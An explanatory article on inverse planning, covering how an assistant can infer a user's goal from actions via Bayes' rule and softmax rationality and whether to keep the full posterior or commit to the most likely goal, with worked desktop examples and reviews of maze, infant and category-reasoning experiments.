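# Acting on an inferred human goal: keeping the probability distribution or committing to the most likely goal

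## Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse planning is a method for inferring a person's goal from their actions. It starts with a model of how a roughly rational planner chooses actions to reach a goal, then uses that model in reverse to assign a probability to each goal the person might have, given what they did. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people understand one another's behaviour, and engineers use the same calculation in robots and software that watch a person and then help.

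An assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions can keep the probability of each possible goal and weigh them all when it chooses how to help, or it can act as though the most likely goal were certain. An assistant that commits to one goal is simpler to build and explain. The question is how much less helpful committing makes it, and when committing makes no difference.

### A user searches for a receipt

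Suppose a desktop assistant can see what a user opens and types at work. The user has one of three goals: to file an expense claim for a past trip, to plan a new trip, or to dispute a card charge. Past use of the machine suggests probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these goals, in that order. These probabilities, set before the assistant has seen any action, are called the prior. The user then searches for an old hotel receipt.

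Researchers have set the prior over goals in quite different ways. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) infers goals from cursor movements and gives every goal the same prior probability. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) models a player on an obstacle course heading for one of several trophies. It makes each trophy's prior inversely proportional to the cost of the shortest plan for reaching it, so nearby trophies start with higher probabilities.

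The calculation also needs a likelihood for each goal: the probability that a user with that goal would take the observed action. It is easy to read this the wrong way round. A likelihood of 0.88 for the dispute means that people disputing a charge would search for the receipt 88 times in 100. It does not mean that someone searching for a receipt is 88% likely to be disputing a charge. Bayes' rule converts likelihoods into probabilities of goals:

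P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of P(action | g) × P(g) over every candidate goal g)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate goal after the assistant has seen the action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, applied the rule to figures moving through simple mazes. In their version every term also depends on the environment, because the layout of the walls can change whether a step makes sense. On the desktop the environment would include which files exist and which windows are open.

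### From values to likelihoods

An observer could estimate likelihoods by counting how often people with each goal take each action, but this requires a large record of past behaviour, and the counts may be useless once the situation changes. Baker and colleagues computed the likelihoods from a planner instead. In their mazes, every step carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal, so the value of a step is minus the total penalty the figure can expect if it takes that step. Ying and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the lowest-penalty plan that begins with each possible action.

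The planner supplies a value for every action under every goal. A choice rule then has to turn values into probabilities, and the usual one is the softmax rule, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the actions open to the person gives the actual probabilities. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action for the goal, and a higher β means less noise. Some work, such as *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), instead uses a temperature, which is one over β.

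In a simple example, the user can either search for the receipt or open the calendar, and β is 1. The search is worth 2 and the calendar 0 to someone filing a claim, and also to someone disputing a charge, who needs the receipt as evidence. To someone planning a trip, the search is worth 0 and the calendar 1. If the goal is the claim or the dispute, the probability of a search is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39 ≈ 0.88. If the goal is the trip, it is e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 ÷ 3.72 ≈ 0.27.

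| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the search | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an expense claim | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.440 | 0.63 |
| Plan a trip | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| Dispute a charge | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.697, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. With a list this short, the calculation is exact. For a longer sequence of actions, one multiplies the likelihoods step by step, as Ying and colleagues do. If the user faced the same choice again and made a second receipt search, the posterior would move to 0.69, 0.04 and 0.27.

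Planning a trip remains a possible goal after one search for old receipts, because in this model people planning trips search for them about a quarter of the time. Perhaps they want the name of the hotel, but the softmax rule does not include such reasons and treats the search as noise.

The claim is now the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.63. Statisticians call the candidate with the highest posterior probability the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, or the mode. It is a point estimate, a single goal or objective used in place of the whole posterior. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that point estimates drawn from a limited amount of behaviour fail to capture the uncertainty and noise in it. On the desktop, an assistant that kept only the claim would lose the 0.37 probability that the user is doing something else, and the information that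 most of it belongs to the dispute. Whether this loss matters depends on what help the assistant can give.

### What the search cannot separate

The search also raised the probability of the dispute, from 0.20 to 0.25. For any two goals, the odds after an action equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The likelihood of the search is 0.88 under the claim and 0.27 under the trip, so the odds of the claim against the trip rise from 5:3 to about 5.5:1. The search serves the dispute as well as it serves the claim, so its likelihood is 0.88 under both, and the odds between them stay at 5:2. The search therefore takes probability from the trip and divides it between the claim and the dispute in the proportion they already had.

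If the user had opened the calendar, the posterior would be about 0.20 for the claim, 0.72 for the trip and 0.08 for the dispute. The odds of the claim against the dispute would still be 5 to 2, so this action would have been no better for distinguishing between them.

Actions often serve several goals at once. Baker and colleagues describe a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which are useful for both a frittata and a soufflé. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, imagine a friend in the kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself shows which. Csibra and Gergely class goal inference as an inverse problem, in which many causes fit the same data and picking one out requires further assumptions. Vision poses the same kind of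 problem, since countless arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the retina.

In the kitchen example, what we know about people, cups and the situation is usually enough to identify the goal. In the desktop example, the assistant's only information for distinguishing claims from disputes is its prior, so the 5 to 2 ratio is only as reliable as that prior.

Some moments reveal much more about a person's goal than others, and an observer can compute which. For each state, the robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calculates how much the actions it would expect under different goals differ. States where they differ greatly count as critical decision points, because the person's next action there helps tell the goals apart. The user's choice between the receipt and the calendar helps distinguish the trip from the other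 two goals, but it doesn't help distinguish the claim from the dispute. To tell those two apart, the assistant would have to wait until the user opened, say, the expense form or the card issuer's website.

### The rationality parameter

β controls how much weight a single action carries. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), moving β from zero to infinity takes the softmax rule from completely random choice to choice that is always optimal. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to search or to open the calendar whatever the goal, so the search carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. At β = 3 the posterior is 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28. As β grows without limit the trip falls to zero and the claim rises towards 5/7, about 0.71, where it stops. No assumption about how rational the user is can get it past that point, because the dispute predicts the search just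 as well.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that multiplying every reward by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Choices therefore determine only the product of β and the reward scale. The *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* model uses a β of 10, fitted to 1,968 cursor trajectories with known goals. It scores each movement by how far it departs from the best one, on its own scale, so the higher β does not show that those users are more rational than the one looking for a receipt.

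The softmax rule is used partly for convenience, but there is also a more principled case for it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives softmax as the only consistent rule when three axioms all suit the domain, which leaves only β to choose. The axiom that seems easiest to doubt is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to stay the same whatever other actions are available. If the desktop has two search boxes that do the same thing, softmax counts them as separate actions. The probability of the trip after a search through either box is then 0.16 instead of 0.12, even though the extra box is no evidence that the person is planning a trip.

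*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions alternatives to softmax such as random-utility models, which are common in marketing research and assume that a person picks the best option after random disturbances to each option's value. (If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is softmax.) It also holds that inferring preferences accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality, which represent people as having limited time and attention. Ying and colleagues concede that softmax accounts only for unsystematic departures from the best action, and plenty of human error is systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes softmax as the standard model of human decision-making. It proposes keeping softmax but letting β vary from one piece of human feedback to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

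### Where the idea comes from

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described the informal version, a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. One treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as circumstances dictate. β can be thought of as quantifying that revision.

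Developmental psychologists then found something similar in infants. In one experiment, which *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) recounts, infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, infants looked longer when the circle repeated its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of a violated expectation. The proposed explanation is that infants apply the principle of rational action, which holds that a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way available of reaching it. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds apply this principle before they reason about mental states.

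Later work supports the same conclusion. In a control experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds saw a figure just after a helper had cleared its direct path to an object. The infants looked longer when the figure took an unnecessary detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if this effect was real as if it was not, a ratio known as the Bayes factor.

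The infant researchers had described this reasoning as close to deduction. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, thought deduction was hopeless for a problem with so many sources of uncertainty. They proposed a probabilistic version of the rationality principle, the softmax rule above, and suggested the name "inverse planning" by analogy with the saying that vision is inverse graphics. They and others later compared the resulting probabilities with people's judgments.

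Computer scientists were meanwhile studying nearly the same problem, which they called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward, and the inverse problem is to recover the reward function from the behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, identified the central difficulty that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. It offered a rule of thumb for choosing one, which was to prefer the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), by Ramachandran and Amir, instead derived a probability distribution over reward functions, so the choice between committing and keeping the distribution is almost as old as the field. Inverse planning adds a restriction to goals that people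 would recognise as goals, such as reaching an object, perhaps via another place.

### Watching without asking

All of this assumes that the user searched for the receipt because they wanted it. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished in 1981 between keyhole recognition, where the observer simply watches a person's normal actions, and intended recognition, where the person cooperates and acts so that the observer will understand. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) defines keyhole recognition more strictly, requiring that the person be unaware of the observer and unaffected by it.

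Passive observation is a little broader than that strict definition. It means watching behaviour that the person does not intend as a message to the observer, without asking or testing. An office worker may know that the assistant is running and still look for the receipt only because the form requires one. If the worker opened the expense form to prompt the assistant to fill it in, the likelihoods above would be wrong, because part of the action's value would come from its effect on the assistant. An assistant that put a question on the screen, or moved a window to see what the worker did next, would not be observing passively.

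## How well inverse planning matches human judgments

The receipt example shows what an ideal observer would conclude from one search. Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people draw similar conclusions. In the first, 16 people watched a small circle leave a trail as it moved through a maze seen from above. The instructions described the circle as an alien heading for a goal. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goal A in the upper right corner, goal B in the lower right, and goal C in one of four places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap the alien could pass through.

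Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal. Participants picked the goal they thought most likely, then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "Equally likely" through "Half as likely" to "Extremely unlikely". The researchers scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them across the 16 participants. This gave a human probability for every goal in each of 99 animations, which they could compare with a model's posterior.

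### Four models of the alien

Baker and colleagues compared four models, all built on the softmax planner and Bayes' rule. The fixed-goal model (M1) assumes the alien has one goal throughout, so any detour counts as noise. The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability that the alien switches goals after each move. The subgoal model (M3) lets the alien pass through some other square on its way to the final goal. The last-movement heuristic (H) uses only the latest move and gives the highest probability to the goal the alien has just moved towards. H is M2 with its switching parameter set to the maximum.

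The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers used cross-validation, testing each model on data they had not used to fit it, so an extra parameter does not by itself raise a model's correlation.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal so far | Experiment 2: goal in hindsight | Experiment 3: next path |
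|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 2, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the alien's path and then judged which goal it had in mind at an earlier, marked point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models assume the same final goal throughout, so they give the same answer for every point on a path. People's answers varied from point to point, and both models matched them poorly.

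In Experiment 1, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgments best with the rationality parameter, β, at 0.5, while the other three models did best at 2 or 2.5. The fixed-goal model cannot represent a change of goal, so it can only account for one by treating the alien as less rational, which means a lower β. In Experiment 2, the best β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the new instructions may have contributed, since they told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. The high correlations therefore don't show that people always use the same value of β.

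### When the last movement is not enough

In Experiment 1, the last-movement heuristic matched human judgments almost as well as the changing-goal model did, with 0.96 against 0.97. When an alien heads straight for a goal, its latest move points the same way as all the earlier ones, so ignoring the earlier moves doesn't make the predictions worse. All four models made similar predictions on most of the animations.

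The heuristic clearly failed only in mazes with a gap in the wall, at the tenth and eleventh steps. Suppose the alien goes around the wall instead of through the gap. By the tenth step, its recent moves fit A and B equally well, so the heuristic gives the two goals nearly equal probabilities. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An alien that wanted B would probably have taken the shortcut through the gap, and the three models that use the whole path account for this.

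At the eleventh step, the alien in some animations makes another move that fits both goals. People continued to favour A, which the heuristic again failed to predict. In the other animations, the alien steps clearly towards B, and people switched to B at once. The heuristic and the changing-goal model both predicted this switch. The subgoal model predicted it only weakly, and the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because one step was not enough to outweigh all the earlier evidence. Only the changing-goal model matched people's judgments in both kinds of animation.

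The evidence that people use the whole path in this task therefore rests on a small share of the trials. In an earlier conference paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tested the changing-goal model at many parameter settings on a nearly identical experiment. The model's correlation with people's ratings never fell below 0.91, even when it drew a new goal at random at every step. A high correlation is easy to get in mazes like these, so the few trials on which the models disagree are more informative than the overall correlation.

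### Predicting a new path

In Experiment 3, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times, and after each trip they predicted its route from a new starting point. One possible route went directly to the goal. The other passed through a square where the alien might have been stopping on purpose. To make this prediction, the model averages over the posterior:

P(next path | actions seen) = the sum of P(next path | g) × P(g | actions seen) over every candidate goal g

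Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.7 to the alien having a regular stop. The alien takes the indirect route with probability 0.9 if it has a regular stop and 0.1 if it doesn't. Averaging over both possibilities gives the indirect route a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. An observer who committed to the stop would predict 0.9.

The subgoal model's predictions correlated with people's at 0.96. People were more likely to infer a stop when the detour was long, and even more likely when the alien passed through the same square from several starting points. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, so its correlation is close to zero. The changing-goal model treats each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicts more such changes, so its predictions are unstable.

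None of the four models fits all three experiments. Baker and colleagues propose that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has. To support this, they calculated how probable each model made the alien's movements in each experiment, without using any human ratings. In every experiment, the model that made the movements most probable also best matched people's ratings. However, this pattern comes from only three experiments, all in mazes.

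### Effort, mistakes and written descriptions

Later work has extended inverse planning beyond adults watching competent aliens. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues asked whether infants infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. Their model assumes that an agent maximises reward minus cost. The infants watched a cartoon character jump a low barrier to reach one companion but refuse to jump a medium barrier. For another companion, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Both companions then stood on level ground, equally easy to reach.

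The infants looked longer when the character chose the first companion, for an average of 28.4 seconds compared with 21.8, which suggests that they expected it to prefer the second. Two further experiments found the same pattern after replacing the barriers with ramps and then gaps in the ground to rule out simpler cues, such as the height of the jump. Across all 80 infants, the averages were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues also found that models based on costs alone, rewards alone or particular visual cues could not explain all of these results together with earlier infant findings.

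Adults have to interpret people who plan badly. Softmax handles this awkwardly because it adds noise to each action but assumes that the person knows the value of every action perfectly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model limited planning instead. Their player in a maze of locked doors searches for a route for a while, sets off with an incomplete plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The player may have to double back for a forgotten key, or may use its only key on the wrong door and never reach the gem it wanted.

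Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, runs this model in reverse:

1. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal drawn from the prior.
2. As observations arrive, it gives each hypothesis a partial plan by running a slightly random search with a randomly chosen limit. It adds to a plan only when the plan no longer covers the current situation.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis.
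4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. It can also bring back a goal it has dropped, in case later actions make that goal plausible again.

Each goal's share of the weight approximates its posterior probability. The observer plans only as far ahead as necessary, so it does not compute a complete solution for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with a softmax model in four settings. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions. The last column gives results for a softmax model that received the observed paths in advance, which a real observer could not have.

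| Setting | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Softmax | Softmax with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Cyberattacks (20 goals) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary softmax model did no better than chance with the gems and the cyberattacks, mostly because its planning calculation never finished properly. When it was given the paths in advance, it beat the new algorithm in every setting at this stage, although it had trailed in three of the four settings a quarter of the way through. The new algorithm is therefore more accurate mainly because it can be run on large problems.

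The algorithm has a clearer advantage in matching human judgments. Eight people judged ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's probabilities and at 0.51 with those of the softmax model that was given the paths in advance. In one path, the player turned back for a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and the algorithm then favoured the blue gem as the likely goal, but the softmax model still favoured the yellow one because it treats undoing an earlier move as fairly ordinary noise. However, this was a small pilot, and the researchers chose the paths to demonstrate this kind of behaviour.

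Both lines of work give the observer a ready-made model of the world. Ying and colleagues' engine for obstacle courses instead starts from written descriptions, which a language model translates into code for the inverse planner. They had 46 people rate how likely each trophy was to be the player's goal, in scenarios drawn from a set of 18. The combined system predicted these ratings better than language models alone did. The largest of those models was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do alone.

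*AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the process by generating the possible goals, selecting which earlier moments matter, and determining whether to consider the person's beliefs as well as their goals. One component carries out Bayesian inference with a given model of the person, alternating with another that revises the model based on the question and the results so far. This removes the need for a hand-written list of goals, but the posterior can still cover only the goals that the system generates.

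### Whether people keep the probabilities

The correlations do not establish that people watching the aliens held a posterior in mind. Participants had to give graded ratings, and averaging can produce graded numbers even from people who are individually certain. If ten of the 16 participants had been sure of A and six sure of B, the averages would have been about 0.63 and 0.38, which also makes A nearly twice as likely as B. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so if every participant had moved every probability halfway towards one third, the correlations would be exactly the same.

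Experiment 3 is a better test because people had to use their beliefs about the goal to predict something else. But none of the four models picks the most likely goal and drops the others before predicting, so the experiment did not compare averaging over goals with committing to one.

Psychologists who study categories have made that comparison. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported in 1994 that people usually predict from the single most likely category. Murphy, Chen and Ross describe a later version of the task in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*. Participants see shapes drawn by several children and learn that someone has found a new square. There is about a 65% chance that Federico drew it, but Cyrus might have. Most of Federico's squares are striped, but black is the better guess when Cyrus's squares are counted too. Participants gave the answer based on both children's drawings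 only 30% of the time. Some of those answers were probably mistakes, and Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 25% of responses in such tasks really combine the categories.

People committed to one child even when two were equally likely to have drawn the new figure. In one experiment, participants mostly said the two were equally likely but still based more than half of their predictions on just one. When one child's drawings appeared above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the upper set. *Category-based predictions* (1996) likewise found that people relied on one category even after the experimenters had stressed the uncertainty.

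When participants first wrote down a probability for every child, instead of only for the most likely one, the share of answers using both children rose from 30% to 87% between two experiments. In a later comparison with random assignment, the shares were 34% and 69%. Telling people the probabilities did not have this effect. Murphy and colleagues think that working out the probability oneself keeps the less likely category in mind. The maze participants in Experiments 1 and 2 also rated every goal, which may have encouraged them to think in probabilities when they would otherwise have settled on one goal.

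Rating every possibility does not always help, however. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, gave people two explanations for the loss of fish and crayfish from a lake: one species of snail, or two other species together. The participants they analysed gave the single species a probability of 66% and the pair 34%, then estimated the chance that bacteria would spread in the lake. Changing "occasionally" to "usually" in the statement that the single species led to bacteria raised the average estimate from 60 to 71. The same change for the pair left the estimate at about 59.

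Weighing both explanations would have raised that last figure by only about 5 points, which is hard to detect when answers vary so much. When the researchers compared participants' answers with what their own ratings implied, the data were only 1.4 times as probable if people fell short of the implied answers as if they did not. This experiment alone is therefore weaker evidence than the flat averages suggest. *Belief digitization*, by Johnson, Merchant and Keil, later reported eight studies with similar results, in which people treated uncertain information as simply true or false when they reasoned from it.

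Of these studies, the closest to goal inference is about motives. In *Predictions from Uncertain Moral Character*, Johnson, Murphy and colleagues (2019) described people such as a driver who hits a cyclist on a one-way street. She probably didn't know that it was one-way, but she may have done it on purpose. Participants judged how likely the person was to do something else wrong, such as driving with an expired registration. Across eight such stories, the average answer was 26% when the innocent explanation was certain, 66% when the immoral one was certain, and 32% when the motive was uncertain. Weighting both explanations by their probabilities would have given about 36%, so people seemed to take the less likely motive into account, though perhaps not enough.

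The averaging problem also applies here. About 19% of responses rated the immoral motive as likelier, so the averages would have fallen in between even if everyone had committed to the motive they thought likelier. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only those who thought the innocent motive likelier. The effect was then significant in three of the eight stories and significantly reversed in one. They found little sign that people gave weight to harmless alternatives, such as the driver being forgetful, but those alternatives would have shifted a correct prediction by less than 3 points, so the researchers could hardly have detected an effect.

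### Choosing instead of predicting

A helpful assistant must choose its own action as well as predict someone else's, and people seem to commit to the most likely possibility less often when choosing than when predicting. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, asked people which careers book a professor should bring to a meeting with a student whose subject she couldn't remember. The student had a 65% chance of studying science and a 35% chance of studying business. The first book was useful to 87% of science students and 3% of business students, the second to 1% of science students and 96% of business students, and the third to 66% of science students and 86% of business students. The first book is best for science, the likelier subject, but the third has the highest overall chance of being useful, at 73% compared with 58% for the first and 34%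 for the second.

In problems like this one, people chose the compromise 70% of the time. Of the 85 people who faced them, 54 chose it on all or all but one of their problems, so this majority doesn't come from averaging over people who each committed to one subject. The comparison with the drawings is imperfect because Chen and colleagues gave participants every percentage they needed. They note that this format may itself encourage people to combine categories. Johnson and colleagues had similarly found that people could do the calculation when they could see all four numbers.

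Another group saw the same problems with the likelier category at 90 to 95%, which makes the book for science students the best choice. They still chose the compromise 34% of the time. Some of what looks like weighing probabilities may therefore be a preference for whichever option does reasonably well in every case, even the unlikely ones.

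## What a momentary objective is

In the maze experiments every goal was a place on a grid, so nobody had to decide what counted as a goal. On the desktop, what counts is less clear. A user who searches for a hotel receipt wants to find the receipt, file an expense claim and get money back, and presumably also has the broader goal of living a good life. An assistant that infers "the goal" must be inferring one of these.

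The momentary objective is what the user is trying to bring about now. Baker and colleagues similarly define a goal, in its most basic form, as the objective of bringing about a particular state of the environment. In their mazes, the step penalties stop once that state is reached. This suggests a rough test, which is to ask what outcome would end the user's present effort. For example, once the claim is submitted, the user closes the windows and does something else.

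### Four things that are not the momentary objective

The table sets the receipt search beside a harder case, a user who is still scrolling through short videos at one in the morning.

| | Searching for a receipt | Scrolling at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary objective | File the expense claim | Watch the next video |
| Subgoal | Find the receipt | Get past the advert |
| Lasting preference | Not to be out of pocket for work travel | Comedy over news |
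| Considered judgment | This is worth doing today | I should have gone to bed at eleven |
| Welfare | Slightly better off | Probably better off asleep |

A subgoal is something the person wants only as a step towards the objective. If the finance department already had the receipt, the user would stop looking for it but would still file the claim. An assistant that mistook the subgoal for the objective might go on to find every other receipt from the trip.

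Almost any goal can be described as a subgoal of something larger. Filing a claim, for example, is a step towards getting the money. The designer of an assistant therefore has some freedom in how broadly to define the candidate goals, and it seems sensible to list them at the level where the help would differ. A claim and a dispute are both ways of recovering money, but they require different forms.

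Baker and colleagues distinguish general preferences, which people carry from one situation to the next, from goals, which arise afresh in each. The user's wish not to be out of pocket is a preference, because it persists even in months when there is nothing to claim. Preferences affect which goals are likely to arise, so they belong in the prior. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, takes a similar approach to predicting the next path of an agent whose goals can change. He infers from its earlier paths how often it adopts each goal and predicts from those frequencies, rather than assuming that it still has its last goal.

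A considered judgment is what the person would endorse after thinking it over. Welfare is what is actually good for them, which they can be wrong about however long they think. All of these agree in the receipt column, which is why an assistant for office work can mostly ignore the differences, but they differ in the scrolling column.

### A means that will not work

Suppose the user opens an expense form that the assistant knows, but the user doesn't, was discontinued by the finance department last month. The user's momentary objective is still to file the claim, so filling in the old form for them would complete the subgoal but defeat the objective. The assistant should point them to the new form.

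The objective may even be impossible to achieve. A user may be trying to file a claim after the deadline has passed, and an assistant that ruled out this objective because it cannot succeed would misread what the user did next.

The same mistake can affect the likelihoods. Suppose the user could open either the old form or the calendar, with β at 1 as before. For someone filing a claim, the calendar is worth 0 and the user believes the form is worth 2, which makes the likelihood of opening the form 0.88. The form's actual value is also 0, so an assistant that used this value would get a likelihood of 0.50 and treat opening the form as much weaker evidence for a claim than it is. The planner inside the inference therefore has to use the user's beliefs, even when the assistant knows they are wrong.

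The maze models avoid this problem by assuming the agent can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. Baker and colleagues sketch a more general model in which the observer infers beliefs and goals together, but did not test it in those experiments.

### A user who changes plans

Baker and colleagues open their paper with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her original goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal.

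Similarly, the desktop user searches for the receipt and then opens the calendar. This could be noise, or they could have dropped the claim and started planning a trip. It could also be an errand within the claim, if the form asks for the dates of the hotel stay. The errand and the change of plan lead to different predictions, since a user on an errand should soon return to the expense form.

To allow for a change of plan, the assistant needs a rule for how goals move between actions. Baker gives one in the appendix to his thesis:

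P(goal now = i | goal before = j) = (1 − γ) × [1 if i = j, otherwise 0] + γ × prior(i)

γ is a number between 0 and 1. Before each new action, the assistant averages its posterior and the prior, with weight 1 − γ on the posterior and γ on the prior. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new action. If γ = 0, the goal never changes.

After the receipt search, the posterior was 0.63 for the claim, 0.12 for the trip and 0.25 for the dispute. Here γ is 0.25, its value in the version of the model that Baker and colleagues use to illustrate their first experiment. Before the calendar opens, the probability of the trip rises to 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16. The probabilities of the claim and the dispute fall to 0.60 and 0.24. The likelihood of opening the calendar is 0.73 for someone planning a trip and 0.12 for someone with either other goal. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood and dividing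 by the sum of the products gives the third row below.

| | Claim | Trip | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| After the calendar, γ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| After the calendar, γ = 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| After the calendar, γ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

At γ = 1 the assistant forgets the search completely, like the last-movement heuristic in the maze experiments.

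These figures depend on the errand. If the calendar were worth 1 to someone filing a claim, because the form requires dates, then with γ at 0.25 the claim would remain more probable than the trip, at 0.52 against 0.38. The update can track a change of goal, but it depends on the planner to identify when a new action still serves the old one.

γ is not quite the probability that the user changes goal, because a goal drawn from the prior can be the one the user already had. With γ = 0.25, a user filing a claim keeps that goal with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. In their 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues used a different rule, in which γ is the probability of a real change and every other goal is equally likely to replace the current one. That rule would give 0.26, 0.60 and 0.14 here. It also moves probability from the claim to the dispute, although neither action helps to tell them apart.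 The later rule leaves their odds at 5 to 2.

The difference γ makes grows with the length of the history. If the user had searched for receipts five times before turning to the trip, an assistant with γ = 0 would put the odds at about 628 to 1 in favor of the claim over the trip, and the user would have to open the calendar four times before the trip took the lead. With γ = 0.25, opening it twice would be enough. The drawback is that earlier actions count for less, so however many times the user searches for receipts, the assistant with γ = 0.25 never puts the probability of the trip much below 0.03. A good value of γ depends on how often people change tasks, and a rate that suits steps in a maze may be far too high for clicks on a desktop.

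The assistant can also revise its estimate of the user's earlier goal. With γ = 0.25, opening the calendar raises the probability that the user was already planning a trip at the time of the search from 0.12 to 0.33. The probability that they are planning one now is 0.54.

An assistant that settled on the claim after the search, and dropped the other goals, can't take any of this into account. It has in effect given those goals a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each new action, so it stays zero even if the user opens the calendar a hundred times. An assistant could instead pick the most likely goal again after every action, and it would then switch to the trip in all three calendar rows of the table. But to do so it has to keep the whole posterior and update it after each action.

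### Which goal the user has, and whether to serve it

The user who is scrolling at one in the morning may not be trying to achieve anything, since each video may simply follow the last. If they are, their momentary objective is to watch the next video, and an assistant could become very confident of this, assigning it a probability of, say, 0.95.

The 0.95 only concerns which goal the user has now. Whether that goal is the right one to serve is a separate uncertainty. The assistant might think there is a 0.3 probability that the user will be glad tomorrow that it helped find more videos. Seeing the user scroll more could raise the 0.95 to 0.99 without changing the 0.3. Other evidence would change the 0.3, such as a bedtime limit that the user set on the phone last week.

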